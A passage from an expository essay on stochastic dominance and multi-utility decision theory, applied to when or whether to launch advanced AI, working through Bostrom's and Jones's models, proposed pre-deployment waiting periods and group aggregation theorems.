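Third-order dominance narrows the class of utility functions to those that bend less sharply as outcomes improve, so that a given risk matters more to people who are already badly off. For example, one lottery has a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 3/4 chance of 4, and another has a 3/4 chance of 2 and a 1/4 chance of 6. Both average 3 and have a variance of 3, and second-order dominance leaves them unranked. The second lottery dominates the first at third order because its variation comes from an unusually good result rather than an unusually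 bad one (own calculation). The test takes the running areas from the second-order test and accumulates them again, and it also requires the dominant lottery's average to be no lower.

Still higher orders of dominance do not help with the problem of catastrophe. Gollier and Kimball describe a much narrower class of utility functions, mixtures of exponentials of the form −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more caution. Someone whose a is close to zero ranks options almost exactly by their averages, while someone whose a is very large ranks them almost entirely by the chance of the worst outcome. People with utility functions in this class therefore still disagree when one option has both the higher average and the higher chance of catastrophe (own calculation).

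Jack Meyer's 1977 approach moves the boundary of the class instead. Ordinary second-order dominance requires agreement among everyone at least as risk-averse as a risk-neutral person. Meyer replaced the risk-neutral person with any chosen reference person. In *Increasing Risk*, Moss explains how to test for this by converting the outcomes to the reference person's utilities and applying the usual running-area test to those.

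A sure 3.5 does not second-order dominate the bold plan's even chance of 1 or 7, because its average is lower. But if the reference person's utility is the square root of the outcome, the sure option is worth about 1.87 to that person and the bold plan about 1.82, so everyone at least as risk-averse prefers the sure 3.5 (own calculation). The method assumes that people can agree on who the least cautious acceptable person is, which may be as hard as agreeing on a scale.

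How cautious that person must be depends on the choice. Caballé and Esteban measure caution by the index −U″(x)/U′(x), the rate at which the utility function bends, taking its lowest value anywhere on the scale. They prove that for any two unranked options there is a threshold above which all risk-averse people agree, while any lower cutoff admits some pair who disagree. For a choice between a sure 50 and a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 0, the threshold is about 0.092, and a person whose index is exactly that everywhere values the step from 0 to 50 at 99 times the step from 50 to 100 (own calculation). Even for a 1% risk, getting everyone to agree on the safe option this way requires excluding most ordinary attitudes.

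We can also widen the class to include people who sometimes seek risk. *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria* (2026) describes the move from first to second order as "a substantial leap", since most people avoid risk at some levels of wealth and seek it at others, and applies in-between orders to group decisions. Xie, Sun and Zou (2026), in *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion*, allow for people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Their test measures the running area on a power of the original scale, and a higher power admits more risk-seeking. A power of 2 gives the earlier squared scale, on which a sure 4 fails against 1 or 7. The sure outcome would have to rise to 5 for this wider group to agree on it (own calculation).

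People's past choices can narrow the class of utility functions too. Gollier and Kimball show that every risk-averse person who turns down an even chance of losing 2 or gaining 4 would also turn down a bet with four results: a 1/3 chance of losing 2, a 1/6 chance of losing 1, a 1/6 chance of gaining 1 and a 1/3 chance of gaining 4. The even bet does not second-order dominate the four-result bet, since it has the higher chance of losing 2, but someone's refusal of it rules out enough attitudes to risk to settle the second choice. A board whose members had all refused one risky release could sometimes reject another in this way without discussing their values again. Almost stochastic dominance, which a later section covers, removes extreme utility functions from the class directly.

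### Whether everyone should dislike risk to society

Disliking risk to one's own savings is different from disliking risk in the number of people who die. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring to avoid a mean-preserving spread in deaths. They discuss legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of two problems, one certain to kill 200 people and the other with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Both kill 200 on average. Sunstein would deal with the unlikely catastrophe first, while a utilitarian who adds up individual utilities treats the two as equally urgent. This utilitarian still belongs to the class that second-order dominance uses, because that class includes people who are neutral about risk.

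People who prefer the spread fall outside it, and surveys find many of them. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list from studies of choices about lives, 13 point towards accepting catastrophe risk, three towards avoiding it, and three are mixed. In a study of the London Underground, 67% of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the opposite. These studies asked hypothetical questions, mostly about fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the wording had a large effect on the answers. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a choice between disease programmes in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when they described the same choice in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the sure result. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of what people would think about human extinction after careful consideration.

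People sometimes accept a wider spread of outcomes for reasons that hold up better than a change of wording. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to half the islanders would leave 50 people with a 5% chance and 50 with a 15% chance. Both policies lead to ten deaths on average, but the spread in total deaths is wider with equal doses. Yet 52 of the 53 respondents chose equal doses, and their judgments of which option was fairer almost perfectly matched their choices. Thomas Schelling made a related argument about a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective. Flying together means all four could die at once, but it nearly removes the chance that some will be left to grieve for the others.

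Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risk equally. His proof assumed that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, which is unrealistic for many disasters. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends the analysis to linked risks.

Preferring equal doses is not irrational, so we can't expect everyone to be risk-averse about deaths in the way we can expect everyone to prefer fewer deaths. Defenders of catastrophe aversion could reply that the islanders' case leaves fairness out of the outcomes, and that people might turn out to be risk-averse once it is included. But this would require a scale that combines deaths with fairness, and people disagree about that too. Extinction raises fewer of these difficulties, since it leaves no survivors to grieve and treats everyone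 alike. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths can place it lower on the scale, and if it is low enough, even a person who is neutral about risk will choose the safer option.

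## A worked case: launch advanced AI now, later or never

Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have each modelled the decision to launch advanced AI by choosing a utility function and calculating how much extinction risk would be worth taking. Their answers range from about 2% to 97%, depending mainly on how much people gain from success and how quickly additional gains become less valuable. Bostrom's basic model is simple enough for the dominance tests to show which of its conclusions hold without a specific utility function.

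### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI system that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever.

Running the system for longer makes people richer, and the richer they are, the more they stand to lose by dying. Jones measures this loss by v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Society should stop when

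v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

Here c is consumption, u is utility, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly extinction risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, society should run the system until v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A coefficient of 1 gives log utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Above 1, utility has an upper limit. Under log utility, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so raising v by 4 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

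| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. This is below 6, so society should not use the system at all, even under log utility. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the results' sensitivity to the risk matters more than any single result.

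In a second model, society faces the extinction risk once, when it adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth and for a "singularity" that delivers infinite consumption immediately. He does both calculations with and without a halving of the death rate.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
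|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Someone with a coefficient of 1.01 should accept a 10% risk of extinction in return for 10% growth, and someone with a coefficient of 2 should refuse it. They accept the same forecast and both dislike gambling with their consumption, so a rule that ranks options only when they agree cannot rank adopting the AI against doing without it. Neither has extreme values, since economists routinely use both utility functions.

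Longer lives make much larger risks acceptable because the ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit their value. When Jones lowers the discount rate, which gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, since extinction destroys more that people value. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because a great many future people would live longer.

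### Counting the years of people now alive

Bostrom starts with length of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy whenever the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%. The result does not depend entirely on such long lives. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would still be 33% (own calculation).

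The choice changes once people can wait for the technology to become safer. Let p₀ be the risk if they launch now, and suppose safety work reduces it continuously at rate r. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The wait that gives the highest life expectancy is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. Putting numbers into Bostrom's formula gives these waits in years (own calculation).

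| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress usually favour an early launch, because waiting adds little safety when progress is slow, and a short wait is enough when it is fast.

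Bostrom then adds other features of people's preferences one at a time. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the distant centuries that a successful launch would add count for less. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. Finally, a person may value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. For example, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, which lengthens the wait again to about 8.4 years (own calculation). Across these versions, the risk at launch is between 15% and 25%.

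Bostrom's coefficient of 0.26 applies to years of life, while Jones's coefficients apply to consumption, so it does not imply that the people in Bostrom's model are less cautious than those in Jones's. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, the coefficient lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93% (own calculation).

Safety probably won't improve at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system to study, lasting weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then a long slowdown. Under these assumptions the best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before launching it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but developers can test it, and a test fails with a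 probability equal to the system's current risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system passes repeatedly and to wait longer if it fails.

Bostrom does not use these models to recommend any particular policy. The models leave out future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. They also assume that a single decision-maker can set the launch date. A real pause might move the work to less careful developers or into military programmes, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent by default.

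### Objections to the life-years calculation

Haggstrom accepts that Bostrom is open about counting only existing people, but argues that researchers are responsible for which question they choose to answer first. The model also leaves out most of what existing people want, including any concern they have for future generations. Haggstrom expects that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. This is a guess rather than a survey result, and people might answer differently if they first thought about how they will otherwise die, but 1% is far below the model's 97%.

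Bostrom considers concern for other living people and thinks it roughly cancels out. An old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and a young person may want an earlier one for a grandparent's. This does not answer the point about future generations. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend the focus on existing people as the correct moral view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth working out separately. He added that governments act more as if they cared about present citizens than about all possible future people. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

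Even a modest concern for future people changes the result a good deal. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that assumption would extend the wait from 9.4 years to about 19.6 and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6% (own calculation).

Another objection is that the model averages outcomes across people. Bostrom notes that the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years, then counts the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Jones makes the same assumption and acknowledges that many people would reject it. Some critics also point out that a model of lifespans cannot represent fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

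Others argue that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer. He estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, 50 more years of safety work would add no more risk of death than a wait of under ten years does now.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step. This objection concerns who may impose the risk, so more accurate estimates of life expectancy would not answer it.

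### Comparing the chances of every length of life

Dominance lets us drop the utility function from Bostrom's basic model while keeping the forecast. Take the outcome to be how many more years a person now alive will live. The only shared value judgment is that a longer life is better. If people launch now, the chance of living more than x years is

(1 − p₀) × e^(−m₁x)

If they wait T years, by which time the launch risk has changed to p₁, the chance is e^(−m₀x) for any x below T. For longer lives it is

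e^(−m₀T) × (1 − p₁) × e^(−m₁(x − T))

Once x is past T, both chances shrink at the same rate, so whichever option is ahead at that point stays ahead. Comparing the two expressions shows that waiting first-order dominates launching now exactly when

(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) ≥ e^((m₀ − m₁)T)

If this inequality holds, waiting is also ahead at every x before T, so this is the only condition to check (own calculation). The left side is the factor by which waiting raises the chance of a safe launch. The right side is about 1.025 for a one-year wait, so a year's delay must raise that chance by at least 2.5% in relative terms to make up for the people who die while waiting.

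The table gives the highest p₁ at which waiting dominates (own calculation).

| Wait | p₀ = 5% | p₀ = 10% | p₀ = 20% | p₀ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.43% | 9.46% | 19.5% | 49.7% |
| 1 year | 2.7% | 7.8% | 18.0% | 48.8% |
| 5 years | impossible | impossible | 9.7% | 43.5% |
| 10 years | impossible | impossible | impossible | 36.3% |

"Impossible" means that waiting would not dominate even if it removed the launch risk completely, because too many people would die during the wait. If today's risk is 10%, dominance is impossible for any wait longer than about 4.3 years. For a one-year wait, it is impossible if today's risk is below 2.4%.

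Where the condition holds, people can agree without settling several of the questions that changed Bostrom's answers. People who discount future years, or who value each extra year less than the last, still prefer a longer life to a shorter one. So as long as they rank lives by length alone, their discount rates and risk-aversion coefficients don't affect which option they prefer.

In this model, launching now never dominates waiting if p₀ is above zero, because it carries an immediate risk of death that waiting does not. This is true even when launching now is clearly better for most people. If the risk is 0.1% and a year's delay would not reduce it, launching now gives an average of 1,399 more years of life and waiting gives 1,365 (own calculation). But a person who cared only about surviving the next week should still wait, so launching now does not dominate.

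Assuming that everyone dislikes risk, as second-order dominance does, barely changes the delay limits. The limit for a one-year wait rises from 7.788% to 7.794% when p₀ is 10%, and the limit for a five-year wait rises from 9.67% to 9.73% when p₀ is 20%. Waiting always has the advantage at short lifespans, and launching now can overtake it only at longer ones. Adding up the area under each option's cumulative distribution curve therefore favours waiting at every lifespan, unless launching now has the higher average. So any wait that raises life expectancy in this model is also better for everyone who is risk-averse about lifespan (own calculation). This gives the formula for the best wait support beyond people who simply maximise life-years.

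### Never launching

First-order dominance cannot rank launching now against never launching unless the launch is certain to be safe or certain to kill everyone.

Never launching second-order dominates launching only when p₀ is at least 97.1%, which is also Bostrom's break-even risk. Below that, launching has the higher average, though some risk-averse people would accept only a far lower risk. The table gives the highest risk acceptable to people whose utility stops rising at a cap (own calculation).

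| Years valued equally up to | Highest acceptable risk from launching now |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2% |
| 10 years | 11.2% |
| 40 years | 35.9% |
| No cap | 97.1% |

At a launch risk of 10%, the person with a one-year cap should never launch, and the person with a ten-year cap should launch now. The choice between launching later and never launching also depends on the cap. People may therefore agree that waiting is better than launching today and still disagree about whether anyone should ever launch.

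### Where agreement on delay breaks

The limits so far apply to someone with 40 years left. Someone with a life expectancy of ten years has much more to lose by waiting. If the risk is 10% today, a year's delay dominates for that person only if it brings the risk down to about 0.6% (own calculation). If the delay brings the risk down to 5%, everyone with 40 years left who ranks lives by length should wait. But a person with ten years left who maximises life expectancy should launch now, because launching gives an average of 1,260 more years and waiting gives 1,204. Bostrom notes the same conflict between the old and ill and the young and healthy, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

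If the reduction in risk is smaller, people with different goals disagree about whether to wait, even if they all have 40 years left and accept the same forecast. Suppose a year of safety work lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. People who want to minimise the chance of human extinction should wait, while those who want to maximise the life-years of existing people should launch now. In Bostrom's model, launching now gives existing people an average of 1,260 years, compared with about 1,244 if they wait, because the deaths during the year outweigh the benefit of a safer launch (own calculation).

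This second result depends heavily on the model's constant death rate. A rate of 1/40 means about 2.5% of people die in the first year, whereas Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but overstates early deaths. With the actual death rate, a one-year wait would dominate for a randomly chosen person if it cut the risk from 10% to about 9.4%, so a fall to 9% would be enough (own calculation). The case for short delays is therefore stronger than the basic model suggests, though people close to death would still have reason to object.

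Suppose life after a successful launch is twice as good as life before it, and people discount the future at 3% a year. A one-year wait then cannot first-order dominate launching now, even if it removes the launch risk entirely, because only launching now offers a chance of the best outcome, a very long life in the new world starting today. People who dislike risk on this discounted, quality-adjusted scale can still agree to wait if the year cuts the risk from 10% to about 6.5% (own calculation). But they have to agree on the discount rate and on how good the new world would be, unless the reduction is large enough to justify waiting on everyone's version of the scale.

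Individual lifespans don't measure what happens to future generations. But any delay that meets the condition for dominance also makes extinction at launch less likely, so people who care mainly about humanity's survival have reason to support it too. They might still object if waiting brought its own extinction risks, such as a war fought with weaker AI systems. Someone worried about liberty might object to how governments would enforce the delay. The lottery over lifespans leaves out both concerns.

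The forecast may be the hardest thing to agree on. For a one-year wait, people using the model must distinguish a 10% risk from a 7.8% one. Bostrom says the safety tests in his model usually could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system with a 10% risk would pass a single test 90% of the time, and one with a 7.8% risk would pass 92.2% of the time (own calculation). Developers would need many independent tests or other strong evidence that the safety work had succeeded.

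### The 60-to-90-day waiting period

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a much shorter delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

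If the wait postponed a launch by 90 days, it would have to cut a 10% risk to 9.46% to dominate launching at once. A 60-day wait would have to cut it to 9.64%. At the actual death rate, the 90-day limit would be about 9.85% (own calculation). Studying a finished system for three months could plausibly achieve these small reductions. But Amodei's proposal concerns when a model may help build its successor, not when the public may use it or when anyone launches superintelligence, so the length of the wait is not the T in the formula.

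Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the total delay using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait for each new system delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Researchers can keep working with the previous system during each wait, which limits the delay. If we use these delays as T, the 60-day wait would have to cut a 10% launch risk to about 9.2%, and the 14-day wait would have to cut it to about 9.8% (own calculation).

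Whether they would do so depends on how developers use the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. He wants to slow development but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

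A delay of a few months can satisfy the dominance condition with a modest improvement in safety, but a delay of many years can satisfy it only if the risk of launching today is high. In Bostrom's model, that risk must be above about 22% for a ten-year delay to dominate, even if the delay would remove the risk completely (own calculation). Someone who puts today's risk at 10% could still favour waiting ten years, for example to protect future generations, but would need to defend that choice on grounds that some people who want a longer life could reject.

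## Ranking by unanimity across many utility functions and forecasts

First-order dominance cannot rank launching advanced AI against never launching, because it allows people to value a world without superintelligence anywhere between catastrophe and success. Two people might disagree over whether that world is worth 60% or 90% as much as success, but hardly anyone would put it at 1%. A unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if every utility function in a given set does, so excluding functions with such extreme values leaves less room for disagreement.

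### A contested status quo

Suppose a gamble brings a gain with probability p and a loss otherwise. The loss has utility 0, the gain 1, and the status quo a. The gamble's expected utility is p, so a person should accept it if p is higher than a. If everyone's value of a is between 0.6 and 0.9, they all reject the gamble when p is below 0.6 and all accept it when p is above 0.9. For any p in between, the gamble and the status quo are unranked (own calculation).

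If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the rule gives no ranking when p is strictly between 0 and 1, because someone whose a is above p rejects the gamble and someone whose a is below p accepts it.

| Values of a in the set | Status quo ranks higher | Unranked | Gamble ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 only | p below 0.75 | never | p above 0.75 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | p up to 0.6 | p between 0.6 and 0.9 | p of 0.9 or more |
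| 0.5 to 1 | p up to 0.5 | p between 0.5 and 1 | only if p = 1 |
| 0 to 1 | only if p = 0 | p between 0 and 1 | only if p = 1 |

The bottom row is first-order dominance. The row above it is second-order dominance on a scale that puts the status quo halfway between the loss and the gain, so risk-averse people value the status quo at 0.5 or more. People who share only a dislike of risk can agree to refuse a gamble with even or worse odds, but they cannot agree to accept any gamble that might fail.

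A range of 0.6 to 0.9 is realistic for some versions of the launch decision. In Bostrom's basic model, the people with caps of 10 and 40 years accepted launch risks of up to 11.2% and 35.9%, so they value never launching at about 0.89 and 0.64 on the scale from catastrophe to success. If everyone's cap were between 10 and 40 years, people would disagree about whether to launch now or never only at risks between 11.2% and 35.9% (own calculation).

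### The axioms and the theorem

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, looked for a single utility function that scores one lottery above another whenever a person prefers it, even if that person cannot compare every pair. McCarthy and colleagues point out that such a function does not fully describe incomplete preferences. In the status-quo example, the function with a at 0.7 fits every ranking the group agrees on, but it also ranks a gamble with p at 0.8 above the status quo, which the group does not do. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

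*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) uses a set of utility functions, which can also represent preferences that leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. Let p ≿ q mean "lottery p is at least as good as lottery q". The theorem has three axioms, apart from the trivial condition that every lottery is at least as good as itself.

Transitivity means that if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.

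Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change their ranking. For every α strictly between 0 and 1,

p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r

The independence axiom implies, for example, that managers who think staged release is at least as good as immediate release should still think so if a regulator has a 50% chance of blocking whichever one they choose. The axiom becomes controversial when people cannot compare the outcomes, as the next section explains.

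Continuity means that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the matching lottery in another, and the sequences approach p and q respectively, then p ≿ q.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

p ≿ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U

If the preferences are also complete, a single utility function is enough, as in the standard theory. The theorem covers outcomes that form a compact metric space, such as a finite list or all incomes from zero to some maximum. The functions in U might belong to different people or, on the interpretation in Leonetti's *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (2022), to one person who is unsure about their future tastes or attitudes to risk.

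If U is the set of all increasing functions, the rule is first-order dominance. If U is the set of all increasing concave functions, the rule is second-order dominance. Once people agree on the order of outcomes, any further agreement about values removes some increasing functions from U, and each removal can only add rankings.

Even loose limits can be enough. First-order dominance did not rank staged release against withholding. Suppose no manager thinks the step from disaster to serious harm is more than 50 times as large as the step from little change to moderate benefit, or that the step from serious harm to little change is more than 10 times as large. If we count the step from little change to moderate benefit as 1, staged release has the higher expected utility by at least

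0.65 − 0.005 × 50 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.10

so it ranks above withholding (own calculation). The managers do not have to agree on how much better a large benefit is than a moderate one.

However, the extra rankings apply to fewer people. People who follow Quiggin's or Buchak's theory respect first-order dominance but violate independence, so the theorem does not cover them. Someone who values the status quo at 0.9 and squares every chance of gain would treat a 92% chance as about 85% and refuse the gamble, although every expected utility maximiser with a between 0.6 and 0.9 would accept it (own calculation).

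### A cone of improvements

The theorem has a geometric explanation. Moving from one lottery to another adds probability to some outcomes and takes the same total away from others. Independence implies that a change that improves one lottery improves any other to which it can be applied, and so does a larger or smaller version of it. Transitivity implies that two improvements in a row add up to an improvement. The improvements therefore form a convex cone, which is a set that includes all sums and positive multiples of its members. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its edges.

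Each utility function divides the possible changes into those that raise expected utility and those that lower it, with a flat boundary between them. If a change lies outside the cone of agreed improvements, we can always draw such a boundary with that change on one side and the whole cone on the other. This boundary gives a utility function for which no agreed improvement lowers expected utility, but the change outside the cone does. U is the set of all such functions.

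In the status-quo example, with a between 0.6 and 0.9, the cone is a wedge with two edges (own calculation).

| Change in probability | Loss | Status quo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a 60% gamble for the status quo | −0.4 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Swap the status quo for a 90% gamble | +0.1 | −1 | +0.9 |

Every change that the whole group accepts is a combination of these swaps. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of loss, 50% of the status quo and 40% of gain, and a safer plan has chances of 2%, 70% and 28%. Moving to the safer plan changes the probabilities by one-fifth of the amounts in the top row, so the safer plan ranks higher. First-order dominance cannot rank these plans, because the safer one also has a lower chance of gain.

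If a can take any value from 0 to 1, the wedge narrows until its edges are the changes from loss to status quo and from status quo to gain. If everyone agrees on a single value of a, the wedge widens to half of all directions, and the group can rank every pair.

The cone is unique, but different sets of utility functions can produce the same ranking. Rescaling a function does not change the ranking, as before, and neither does adding to the set the average of two of its functions. Leonetti shows that two sets produce the same ranking if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone once we add all the constant functions to each.

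A committee whose members value the status quo at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore ranks options the same way as a committee of two members at 0.6 and 0.9. Adding a hundred members at 0.75 would not change the ranking, but adding one at 0.99 would extend the unranked range up to 0.99 (own calculation). The ranking then depends heavily on who decides which values are reasonable enough to include.

### Preferences that no set of utility functions can represent

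Continuity excludes some values that people might hold about AI. Suppose someone thinks no amount of prosperity can justify any increase in the risk of extinction, but prefers prosperity to poverty when the risk is the same. Take a poor world and a rich world, each with a 1% risk. Mixing the poor world with a small chance of a world without risk lowers the overall risk below 1%, so this person prefers the mixture to the rich world, however small the chance. As the chance shrinks towards zero, continuity requires the poor world to be at least as good as the rich one, but this person prefers the rich one (own calculation).

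McCarthy and colleagues prove that preferences must satisfy this form of continuity if a set of real-valued utility functions can represent them. A person who gives reducing extinction risk absolute priority over prosperity needs two scores, one for extinction risk and a less important one for prosperity. A group that includes such people cannot describe everyone's values with one number per outcome.

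McCarthy and colleagues show that this form of continuity, together with independence, guarantees a representation when the space of lotteries has finitely or countably many dimensions. But in every space with uncountably many dimensions, some preferences satisfy both axioms but cannot be represented by any set of real-valued functions. For lotteries with finitely many possible results, the theorem holds under Leonetti's continuity condition exactly when the set of all outcomes is countable. Dubra and colleagues avoid the problem with a stronger continuity condition.

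McCarthy and colleagues also offer a remedy, countable domination. In their terms, one comparison covers another if the second's difference in value is at most finitely many times the first's. If some countable list of comparisons covers all the rest, their continuity axiom is again sufficient. Managers who sort outcomes into five categories don't need to worry about this, because their lotteries have only four dimensions, but absolute priorities are a problem even with a short list of outcomes.

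### From one person to a group

Amartya Sen's intersection ordering keeps only the comparisons shared by all the rankings it combines. When each member of a group has complete preferences, this is the unanimous committee described earlier. When members are undecided, each has a set of utility functions, and the group ranks one option above another only if every function in every set does.

A group can rank more options if it weighs its members' utilities against one another. In 1955 John Harsanyi considered a group that, like each of its members, has complete preferences and follows expected utility theory. If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. If it also respects their unanimous preferences, none of the weights needs to be negative.

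Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, dropped completeness for both the individuals and the group. Under a technical condition, which a minimal amount of agreement among the members guarantees, every utility function in the group's set has the form

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

Each uᵢ comes from person i's own set, the weights θᵢ are nonnegative, and the constant γ does not affect any ranking. The theorem doesn't specify how many of these sums the group must use. A group that uses all of them ranks only what its members unanimously rank, while a group that uses one ranks every pair, even when no member can.

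Suppose half of a group values the status quo at 0.6 and the other half at 0.9. Unanimity then cannot rank the status quo against any gamble valued between those figures. If the two halves agree that each should get between 40% and 60% of the weight, the group's value for the status quo narrows to between 0.72 and 0.78 (own calculation). But they must also agree that the difference between loss and gain matters equally to both halves, which again requires matching people's scales.

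The weights may also depend on which utility functions the group uses. In an example from Danan and colleagues, the group gives the second person a quarter of the weight under one of their utility functions and three quarters under the other. The group therefore cannot always decide how much each person counts before deciding how to interpret each person's values.

The 2015 theorem covers one fixed collection of preferences. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) considers rules that work for any preferences people might have, and assumes that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members value those two. The only such rule that is complete, satisfies independence and respects unanimous indifference is one that treats all options as equally good.

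Suppose everyone is so undecided between x and y that their utility functions put x anywhere from 10 points better to 10 points worse. Swapping x and y leaves the situation the same, so a group that must rank them has to call them equal. Danan shows that the group must still call them equal if people become less undecided and drop some of those functions, because under independence a ranking that holds for a larger set of functions holds for any smaller one. Any set of utility differences fits inside such a symmetric range, so the group would have to call every pair equal.

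A group can avoid this result by leaving some pairs of options unranked. It fixes a range of weights and ranks one option above another only when the first ranks higher under every weighting in that range, for every utility function of every member. The members' indecision therefore carries over to the group. If one person's a runs from 0.6 to 0.7 and another's from 0.8 to 0.9, a group that weighs them equally has a range of 0.7 to 0.8 (own calculation). Danan also considers a second stage that ranks the remaining pairs by the least favourable weighting. A later section compares several such rules.

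### When forecasts differ too

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Danan and colleagues note that Harsanyi's positive result becomes an impossibility result when people form their own probabilities, unless those probabilities are identical.

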